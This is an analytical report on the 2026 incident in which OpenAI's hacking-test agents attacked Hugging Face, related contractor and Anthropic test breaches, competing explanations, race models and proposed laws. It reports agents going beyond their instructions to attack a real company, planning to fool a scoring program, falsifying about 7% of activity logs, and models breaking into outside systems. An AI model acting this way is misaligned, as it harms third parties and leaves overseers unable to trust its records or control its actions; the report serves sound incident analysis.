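
OpenAI gives most space to the explanation that its models misbehaved. It had not told them to attack anyone, and according to Wijk and colleagues, each agent's instructions made clear that it should use one particular weakness in its target program. The reviewers counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These were separate runs of two models, about 95% from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and about 5% from the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

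The agents' written reasoning suggests that many of them noticed the problem. One wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", and weighed this against its goal of finding a solution. Others refused to take part, and one described the activity on the board as "clearly unethical". Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, but passages like these make it harder to argue that the agents simply mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise.

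The message board amounted to a large substitution test. Of the 533 agents active on it during the main attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so the result is weak evidence of how a differently trained model would have acted. But removing a few "rogue" agents would have achieved nothing, because most of the others behaved the same way. The cause must lie in the training and the test conditions, both of which OpenAI controlled.

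OpenAI and the outside reviewers describe the agents' goal differently. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the review, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents had found a general way to produce the answers within four hours. He writes that they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating, and that most joined the attack to learn how the program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scoring program did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

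How to prevent such breaches depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were mainly looking for answers, OpenAI could have kept the answers out of reach. If they were trying to make impossible tasks look solved, it would help more to remove those tasks or to reward an agent for reporting that it cannot solve one.

### The company as the cause

Critics objected to this emphasis as soon as OpenAI disclosed the incident. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that switching off safeguards was "a human decision" and that the AI system had followed its instructions. He is right that people decided to switch off the safeguards, but the reviewers later found that the agents went beyond their instructions and in many cases wrote that they were doing so. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University,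 took the opposite view, telling the same newspaper that the AI had done the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell".

In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, goes further than Cools and blames the company for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. She also thinks that talk of autonomous models benefits OpenAI by excusing it and making its products seem powerful. One researcher quoted by Scientific American suggested that OpenAI should have completely isolated the test environment, though he acknowledged that he did not know how it was set up.

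OpenAI's reply, in effect, is that the agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses in supporting software. This is a fair answer to the charge that staff ignored a known fault, but it does not explain why software exposed to hacking agents was connected to the internet. OpenAI had kept the connection because some work required downloading software packages. After the incident, it blocked the test environments' access to the download service, and later removed the service from them entirely. The stricter arrangement was therefore possible, though it may have made some research slower or more awkward.

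Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* adds that the agents' techniques were largely familiar from attacks by human hackers. Recorded Future sells security services, so it has an interest in describing the problem as one that security work can solve. If Recorded Future is right, though, OpenAI's security staff only had to foresee that an AI agent might carry out a familiar kind of attack.

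Townhall, a conservative site, published a stronger version of this argument. It summarised an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as concluding that the incident was mainly a human failure, and said that engineers watched the model exploit a weakness and let the experiment continue. This account conflates two separate events. Staff did let a test continue in June after seeing agents misuse an internal service, but OpenAI took that service offline on 5 July and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over. The June decision is evidence of poor judgement, but not of anyone knowingly allowing an attack on another company.

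*AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* counts Hugging Face's vulnerable production database as the second big lapse, after OpenAI's lack of protections. The attack had begun in earnest on a Saturday, and Hugging Face later wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". Better security at Hugging Face might have limited the damage, but the company had not chosen to take part in the experiment.

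Organisational failure is the best-supported explanation, because it rests on dated events that OpenAI itself reported. Employees noticed warnings that did not reach the right people, and the company ran a dangerous test without its monitors, then resumed testing before anyone understood what the agents had been doing. The models' behaviour was also a cause, and some companies may soon train models to stop when a task turns out to be impossible. But OpenAI ran the test to find out how dangerous its models could be, so it needed to plan for them being dangerous.

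### How much haste explains

A third explanation is that OpenAI was careless because it was hurrying to build and sell better models. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, writes that companies are "rushing ahead" and spending trillions of dollars to build AI systems as fast as possible. His claim describes the industry and doesn't show why someone at OpenAI let a particular test continue.

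The quick restart in July is consistent with haste. OpenAI later said that its training pause came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", which would have given it a reason to avoid delay. But the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it had no launch date of its own. The leaders may also have believed that their repairs had solved the problem and seen no reason to wait, even without a deadline.

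Better evidence would resemble what investigators found after Challenger, such as a schedule that depended on the test results, or a message in which a manager refused a request for more time. Nobody has published any such evidence about these tests.

Some critics suspected a commercial motive in the way OpenAI presented the incident. Its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) had a headline in which OpenAI and Hugging Face "partner to address" a security incident. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI could have tried to benefit from the incident without staging it, and staging an attack by 700 agents on another firm would have been reckless. Hutchins was criticizing how OpenAI presented the incident, so his remark is not evidence of what caused it.

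### What the outside reviewers could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, received about 1,300 records of agents' work and spoke with nine researchers. OpenAI did not pay them but provided the computing they needed.

OpenAI agreed to seven questions. Six were about what the models had done and how. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The reviewers' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards were effective, how well OpenAI had investigated, or whether its remedies would work. OpenAI also set the dates the review covered, which began on 26 June and so excluded the observation in May. Almost all the data came from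 7 July or later, after the decisions to let the June test continue and to restart in July.

The review therefore provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about OpenAI's managers. An investigation that looks only at what a machine did will tend to find the causes in the machine, even if the investigators are honest. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged these limits. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, but they wrote that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

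The evidence about the agents also had weaknesses. The reviewers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and wrote that they could not rule out having been misled by it. They also could not run the main research model to test its behavior under other conditions.

Agents had also falsified at least 96 of the records, about 7%, so that the log showed something other than what they had done. All the cases the reviewers found were small, obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI writes in its technical report that no attempt it observed had altered the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different attempts or different logs, but the conflict matters because investigators of an AI agent ask for the activity log first.

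Forlini also noted that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents and did not answer her question about it. The reviewers' description of the instructions partly fills this gap. The blogger thezvi (2026) complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report lacked self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing the processes and practices behind its response.

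To choose between the explanations, an investigator would still need to know:

- whom the internal team told about the forbidden internet access in May
- why on-call staff thought the June test could continue, and whether they had the authority to stop it
- who approved the restart on 7 July, and what that person knew
- whether anyone had proposed running the existing monitors on these tests, and what it would have cost
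- which schedules or launch decisions depended on the results.

METR has asked for broader investigations in future. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted a neutral party to have access like the NTSB's after a crash. METR's proposal would reveal more about the model, but access like the NTSB's could also include staff interviews and internal messages, which would help more with the questions listed above.

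### One contractor and four developers

Irregular's incidents had a simpler technical cause. At a Bloomberg event in London in November 2026, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the controls meant to isolate the tests had not been set up as intended because of "a misunderstanding due to an error". In some cases, models then broke into external websites and other computer systems. Bloomberg reports that Lahav attributed the incidents to human error and time pressures at his company.

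Anthropic had described a similar failure in the summer. thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* recounts Anthropic's disclosure that a test environment had open internet access in 141,006 runs "due to a miscommunication". In three of them, or about one in 47,000, a model broke into a real company. The failure resembles the one in Lahav's account, which suggests that these were Irregular's tests, but the two descriptions do not confirm it. Anthropic found the breaches only when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure.

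The low rate helps explain why nobody noticed sooner. Someone who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had only about a 2% chance of finding one of the three. Searching runs for bad behaviour was therefore a poor way to discover the fault. Trying to open an outside website from the test environment would have revealed it at once.

Lahav said the fix was "actually very straightforward" and took place "during the same day where everything happened". Bloomberg notes that he has disclosed few technical details, and that an 11,000-word post he published in August did not address what had gone wrong. It is unclear which day he meant. If the fault lasted through many tests, the fix can only have come on the day someone discovered it. A quick repair is little evidence of how long the danger had lasted, and it weakens the company's defence under the Hand formula, because a precaution that takes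 less than a day imposes little burden.

Lahav's remarks, as Bloomberg reports them, do not identify who made the error or who created the time pressures. If Irregular accepted more work than its staff could do carefully, the cause was poor management. If the developers demanded results before their launch dates, they contributed to the pressure and gained from the speed, while the owners of the outside systems bore the risk. The contracts and the messages about deadlines would show which explanation is better.

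The error could affect four rival developers because all of them used the same contractor. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that each developer has a 1 in 20 chance of setting up its tests wrongly. If they all work separately, the chance that all four get it wrong is

(1/20)⁴ = 1/160,000.

If a single contractor sets up all the tests in the same way and nobody else checks them, the chance is 1 in 20. The example exaggerates the difference, since separate companies often make similar mistakes, and OpenAI's own test environment failed without Irregular's involvement. Still, four companies that rely on the same contractor do not have four independent layers of protection.

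The developers had reasons to share a contractor. A specialist learns from every test, and Sequoia, an investor in Irregular, praised the "unprecedented access" the contractor gained by working inside the leading AI companies. A shared contractor can also fix a fault for all its customers at once. But a developer that hires an expert may stop checking the expert's work, much as the FAA came to rely on Boeing. Each of the four developers could have protected itself by briefly testing the isolation before running its model.

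Lahav's explanation is also convenient for the developers, who can point to a contractor, and for the contractor, which can point to a setting it has already corrected. The explanation is probably true, since the models did not have to defeat the missing controls, but it leaves out how they behaved once they were online. In one of Anthropic's three cases, the model recognised that its target was real and stopped, while in the other two the models continued. Better isolation would have kept all three away from real companies, but getting the other two to stop once they were online would have required better training.

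### What the companies changed

The remedies correspond to different parts of the explanation, and each has a weakness.

| Remedy | What it is meant to prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a faulty set-up | Another escape by the same route | It does nothing about routes nobody has found |
| Monitoring agents' reasoning | Misbehaviour that goes unnoticed for days | Somebody still has to act on the alert |
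| Stricter isolation | Contact with outside systems | Some tests need software or a realistic network |
| Rewarding agents that stop safely | Cheating on impossible tasks | It may fail in situations unlike the training |
| Pausing training | Further risk while staff carry out the other remedies | The company decides when it is over |
| Halting external cyber tests | Breaches caused by a contractor's set-up | The developer learns less about its model |

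OpenAI's experience shows that correcting a set-up can achieve little on its own. On 5 and 6 July it removed shared passwords and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but by 8 July agents had found another way out. Reconfiguration should work better at Irregular, as long as someone now checks the controls before every test, because the controls there had been missing, not defeated by the models.

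OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most important change may be the rule for the most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, somebody has to show that it is safe to continue, whereas the managers of the Challenger and Columbia shuttle missions required proof that it was unsafe.

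The rule covers only the most severe alerts, and OpenAI decides which ones those are. An alert like the one in June would lead to a pause only if the system or a person rated it severe enough. OpenAI is also working on tools that would end a test automatically when nobody responds.

OpenAI now requires risky programs to run inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls, so that one failure should not open a path to the internet. But Bloomberg reports that Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have argued that the best way to measure some hacking abilities may be to give models controlled access to realistic online environments. If they are right, developers will sometimes want an outside connection, and safety will depend on how well they control that connection.

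OpenAI is also changing its training rewards by expanding the scoring of how an agent completed a task, so that an agent can earn credit for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. This directly addresses the incentive that OpenAI identified in its own training. The company will need new tests to show that the change works, because agents that have learned to stop at one kind of impossible task may still look for shortcuts in another.

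None of these measures compensates Hugging Face, which had to replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and warn its users. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to share the details of the attack with the industry and to provide $100 million worth of computing for building defences. Hugging Face also reported the incident to law enforcement. Hutchins doubted that hacking law fits such a case, because it is aimed at people who knowingly break into a system. Legislators have since proposed new rules.

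Of all the remedies, the pauses disrupted the companies' work the most. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. In August it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and alignment work. When it published its report on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations. The halt removed the risk of another badly isolated test by a contractor, but it also interrupted work meant to find dangerous abilities before a model's release.

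By accepting a delay to give engineers time for repairs, OpenAI showed that it could put safety work ahead of its schedule. It paused after a public attack on another company, while outside investigators and journalists were watching. On 7 July, when only its own staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service, two days of repairs had seemed enough.

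## Does competition explain the carelessness?

OpenAI may have restarted its hacking tests so quickly in July 2026 because it was in a hurry. Many people who study AI risk think competition causes such hurry. In their view, a developer that takes its time loses to one that doesn't, so even careful companies become careless. If they are right, new managers and stricter procedures at one company will achieve little while its rivals keep racing.

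### Accident, misuse and structure

Writers have often divided AI risk into misuse, in which someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. People who worry about misuse try to deter the malicious user, and people who worry about accidents try to make the engineer more patient, competent or cautious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to consider structural risk too, which arises from the situation and incentives people face rather than from one person's malice or error.

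They compared it to an avalanche. Many small events could set one off, so it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep. For AI, the equivalent is to ask how much the overall risk would change if one company became more careful. If it would hardly change, because another company would soon take the same chance, the cause is structural.

One of their examples was the Uber crash in Tempe. They wrote that engineers had switched off an emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. The NTSB's report, published later that year, weakens the example. It gives a technical reason for switching off Volvo's emergency braking, and connects the fear of false alarms with the one-second delay. Engineers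 without competitors would also want to avoid needless hard braking. The pressure may have been real, but it is hard to show that it changed the design.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate category of risk. On this view, the Tempe crash can have a structural cause and also involve incompetence. If the view is right, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. It is more useful to ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other remedies.

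### What the word "accident" excuses

The AI researcher David Krueger attacked the division into accident and misuse more sharply in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) He argued that calling a disaster an accident absolves developers who should have known better, and that calling it misuse is also wrong because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thought the usual case lay in between, because most people are somewhat selfish and accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Without regulation, he expected developers to release AI systems negligently and ignore the externalities.

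Several readers replied that "accident" means only that nobody intended the harm. Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its official name and still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah noted that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong.

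Krueger called this a good point. He answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them towards less caution. He added that he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. Byrnes agreed, and wrote that if two countries' AI systems fought a war and killed everyone, neither word would describe it well.

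Another reader suggested "recklessness" instead. Rob Bensinger warned that researchers who heard the word would examine their own feelings, find nothing reckless and conclude that it did not apply to them. The managers who launched Challenger sincerely believed it was safe, and they might have reacted the same way.

Much of this dispute is about what a word suggests, but Shah's warning matters in practice. If an investigator blames "the race" without saying who created the pressure, and through which contracts, targets or deadlines, nobody will know what to change.

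In the comments on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, the post's author later wrote that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from a complicated mixture of all three. Sorting risks by whichever is "mostly" to blame now seemed confusing. The same discussion includes a scale borrowed from law that grades what people knew:

- Intent: they wanted the harm.
- Oblique intent: they knew it would follow as a side effect.
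- Recklessness: they knew it might happen.
- Negligence: they should have known it might happen.
- Accident: nobody could have expected them to know.

Competition explains recklessness more easily than negligence. A company can knowingly accept a risk to stay ahead, but it gains nothing directly from failing to notice one.

### A race in numbers

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the argument about racing into a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

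Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, e and µ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The table follows from the model's rules.

| A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | Expected value to A | Expected value to B | Chance of disaster |
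|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 59.5% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 59.5% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 56% |

If both teams take every precaution, A gains by cutting its safety to 0.9. B then has a reason to cut its own, and the cuts continue until both reach 0.5. At that point, A would lose by cutting further or by going back up to 0.6. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Each team now expects half of what it would get if both took every precaution.

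The general formula comes from weighing a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and it has made that victory riskier, which costs ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n).

In the example, this gives 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

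Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
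| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, although the effect can reverse when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and so does a higher µ, because capability then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it takes enough risk to stop the second team from catching up. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so with e at 1 a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of only 0.3. Companies that publish test scores at every launch may therefore be increasing the danger, although Armstrong and colleagues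 noted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### What the result depends on

In the model, every precaution slows a team down, but real precautions sometimes save time, because a test that finds a fault early spares the company an outage or a recall. The model also has one race and one winner, whereas AI companies sell competing products side by side and release new ones every few months, so a company that launches a month late still has customers.

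The most important omission may be liability. A disaster costs the team that caused it no more than it costs anyone else. Suppose that this team also had to pay a penalty L, measured in the same units as the prize. With e at 1, the equilibrium becomes

s = µ/n + L/(1 + L),

again with a maximum of 1. In the two-team example, a penalty half as large as the prize cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 17%, and a penalty equal to the prize removes it. The race is therefore dangerous partly because the teams do not pay for the harm they cause. But, as with the Hand formula, the penalty works only if someone can collect it.

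The teams in the model also know the risk exactly and choose it on purpose. They are the "amoral calculators" that Vaughan did not find at NASA. Each would pass the substitution test, since any other team in its place would choose the same safety level. The model can explain why a company decides to spend less on testing, but it doesn't cover cases where staff misunderstand an alert.

### Accidents without rivals

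Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, list an AI race and organisational failures as separate sources of catastrophe. They argue that catastrophes occur even when competition is weak, citing Challenger, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. They also cite a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that accidentally released anthrax in April 1979, killing at least 66 people. Investigators found a procedural failure and poor maintenance.

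They also describe a mistake at OpenAI. Researchers training a model to give helpful, uplifting answers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while cleaning up code. Training then favoured the answers it should have discouraged, and by morning the model was producing hateful and sexually explicit text. A university laboratory with no competitors could make this mistake as easily as a company in a hurry.

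These examples show that serious accidents can happen without competition, but they are weaker evidence that incentives did not matter. NASA had promised 24 flights a year and the Soviet plants rewarded electricity production, so both put pressure on their staff without a commercial rival. Reducing competition may therefore not fix bad incentives. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, because fewer teams usually means less risk, but the Soviet nuclear industry already had a single owner and its incentives were still bad.

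A more recent case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell. In August 2026 it reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a security test. According to Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Competition may have influenced how Anthropic trained the model, but a race to launch products cannot explain how the institute set up its test.

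### Drift inside AI companies

Barkett and colleagues applied the theory of normalisation of deviance to AI companies in September 2026, and they also locate the danger inside organisations. They describe four mechanisms, three of which are familiar from the Challenger and 737 MAX accidents: production pressure, false assurance from earlier success, and the weakening of independent oversight. The fourth is structural secrecy, in which the division of work between teams and levels of management keeps warnings from people who could act on them.

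Barkett and colleagues think all four are present in AI development. Companies treat a good benchmark score or an uneventful launch as evidence that the next model will be safe too. The companies also write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees did safety analysis for the FAA. An OpenAI team saw the message board in May, but by OpenAI's account its leaders were still unaware of the board's significance in early July, which fits structural secrecy.

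In this account, competition is one source of pressure, and people drift into danger without choosing it. That is quite different from the race model, yet Barkett and colleagues cite the race model to support their claim that the burden of proof at AI companies has shifted as it did at NASA. They also cite a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom for this claim, published before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Neither work is evidence of what happens in those companies' meetings.

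The comparison with past disasters shows how competent people can follow their procedures and still cause a disaster. It cannot show how likely this is, because every case ended badly. If the same four mechanisms were present in 30 organisations and only three had disasters, a study of those three would find the mechanisms every time, even though the other 27 had them too. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "consistency is not proof". They also point out that engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI system's odd behaviour is a warning. AI developers also discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough.

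Researchers could test the theory by studying how AI companies revise their published safety policies. If the companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and the thresholds for action should become more precise or stricter. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events, and the rules should become looser and make more allowance for what rivals do.

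### A dropped pledge and two pauses

Anthropic made such a revision in February 2026. It had previously pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the pledge. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen".

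Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving extremely capable models, such as one that could automate the work of large research teams. The first is when Anthropic has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a good case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and it can't yet do the same. The first condition resembles the race model with full information, in which only a team with a large lead takes every precaution. But the teams in that model cut safety for their own benefit, while Anthropic says that falling behind would make the world less safe. That argument also suits its commercial interests, so we can't tell from the policy alone which motive mattered more.

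When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2026) blamed the political climate and the difficulty of deciding when a model had crossed a threshold, as well as competition. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest security measures alone.

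Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have led to expensive safeguards or even a pause. They also trace how the allowance for competitors grew. The 2023 version let Anthropic relax its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The next version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. By 2026 competitors' behaviour had become the main reason for the policy's new structure.

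This sequence fits the pattern that Barkett and colleagues expect when deviance becomes normal. Learning better fits Anthropic's decisions to keep its existing safeguards and to promise a detailed risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund concluded that openness about the constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep, though they feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is more critical and describes the revision as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, so researchers could compare many revisions instead of arguing over this one.

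Anthropic's experience is also some evidence against the race model. Anthropic says that it introduced its current safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Competition can therefore sometimes spread precautions, at least while their cost is reasonable.

Semafor reports that by early 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work anyway. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August. Anthropic disclosed its own only on 31 August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). When OpenAI announced its pause, it therefore had no public promise that Anthropic would slow down too.

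The pauses show that a company can stop some of its work for a few weeks without an agreement. They are weaker evidence about the longer pause that Anthropic's old pledge might have required, which could have lasted until new safeguards existed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI continued its smaller training runs and its work on customer products. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the cost of the delay. Pausing may also have been in the companies' own interest, because the break-ins were public and carrying on might have lost them customers or led to harsher regulation.

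An earlier decision is better evidence that Anthropic would give up some speed for safety. Gizmodo reports that from early April, months before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But this work also helps Anthropic commercially, since customers want reliable and secure products.

### Evidence that would separate the two

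Competition gives a company a reason to skip precautions that take a lot of time or money, but hardly any reason to skip quick, inexpensive ones. The time and money a missing precaution would have taken are therefore a useful clue to whether competition explains its absence.

| Evidence | Suggests competition | Suggests poor management |
|---|---|---|
| The missing precaution | It would have delayed a launch by weeks | It would have taken a few hours |
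| Timing | Testing shrinks when a rival is about to launch | Testing is equally poor at other times |
| Projects with no launch date | They are noticeably safer | They have the same failures |
| Companies under similar pressure | They fail at similar rates | One fails much more often |
| A rule that binds all competitors | Failures become rarer | Badly run companies keep failing |

By this standard, the 2026 breaches look more like poor management. OpenAI already had monitors that it did not use on its hacking tests, and anyone could have checked Anthropic's test environment by trying to open an outside website. The main model in the Hugging Face attack had no launch date. Competition more plausibly explains decisions that take time or money, such as how long to wait before restarting the tests or how much to spend on isolating them.

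Competition may not explain some of the failures. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has named its reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of such severe misbehaviour, which remains difficult to find in advance. If nobody in the field yet knew how to detect it, a slower or better-run company might have missed it too. An outside team could test this by giving researchers the same models and tools, with no deadline, and seeing whether they find the problem.

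Competition can also cause poor management. A company that expands quickly to keep up with its rivals may give each engineer more tests than they have time to supervise properly, until someone forgets a five-minute check. To find out whether this happened, investigators would need records of how many tests each engineer handled in the months before the failure, and of whether managers had refused requests for more staff and why.

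## What companies and legislators proposed in 2026

Companies and legislators made proposals before they had records showing whether haste or poor management had caused the breaches. Some proposals would punish individual decision-makers, while others would change how companies manage risk or make unsafe releases less profitable. Each assumes an explanation, even where its sponsors don't state one.

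Congress had enacted none of the main proposals by the start of December 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a federal law, and President Trump resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one, which the Democrats will control.

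### Prison for reckless decisions

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the harshest bill on 23 September. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the bill's prohibitions and compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals outside companies if they violate the law recklessly. It also reported that the bill was still in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban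 artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which the summary defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The Next Web's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) reports that the pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that number in about a month.

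An executive can count operations much more easily than judge whether a system matches humans across "a broad range" of tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to deceive humans among the "precursor characteristics" the bill would also ban. If the final text doesn't say how much deception counts, prosecutors will struggle to prove that anyone knowingly risked building a banned system.

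That matters because American criminal law usually counts people as reckless only if they knew of the risk, so a similar standard might not have covered the managers who launched Challenger in good faith. The bill also punishes violations of its own bans and pauses, not careless management in general, so a badly isolated security test would be a crime only if it broke one of those rules.

Fines are limited by what a company owns, and insurers or shareholders may end up paying them. The threat of prison addresses this weakness because executives must serve their sentences themselves. For a firm that has $50 million to lose but could cause $1 billion of damage, prison may be the only penalty large enough to influence the decision. So although the bill punishes individuals, part of the case for it is about incentives.

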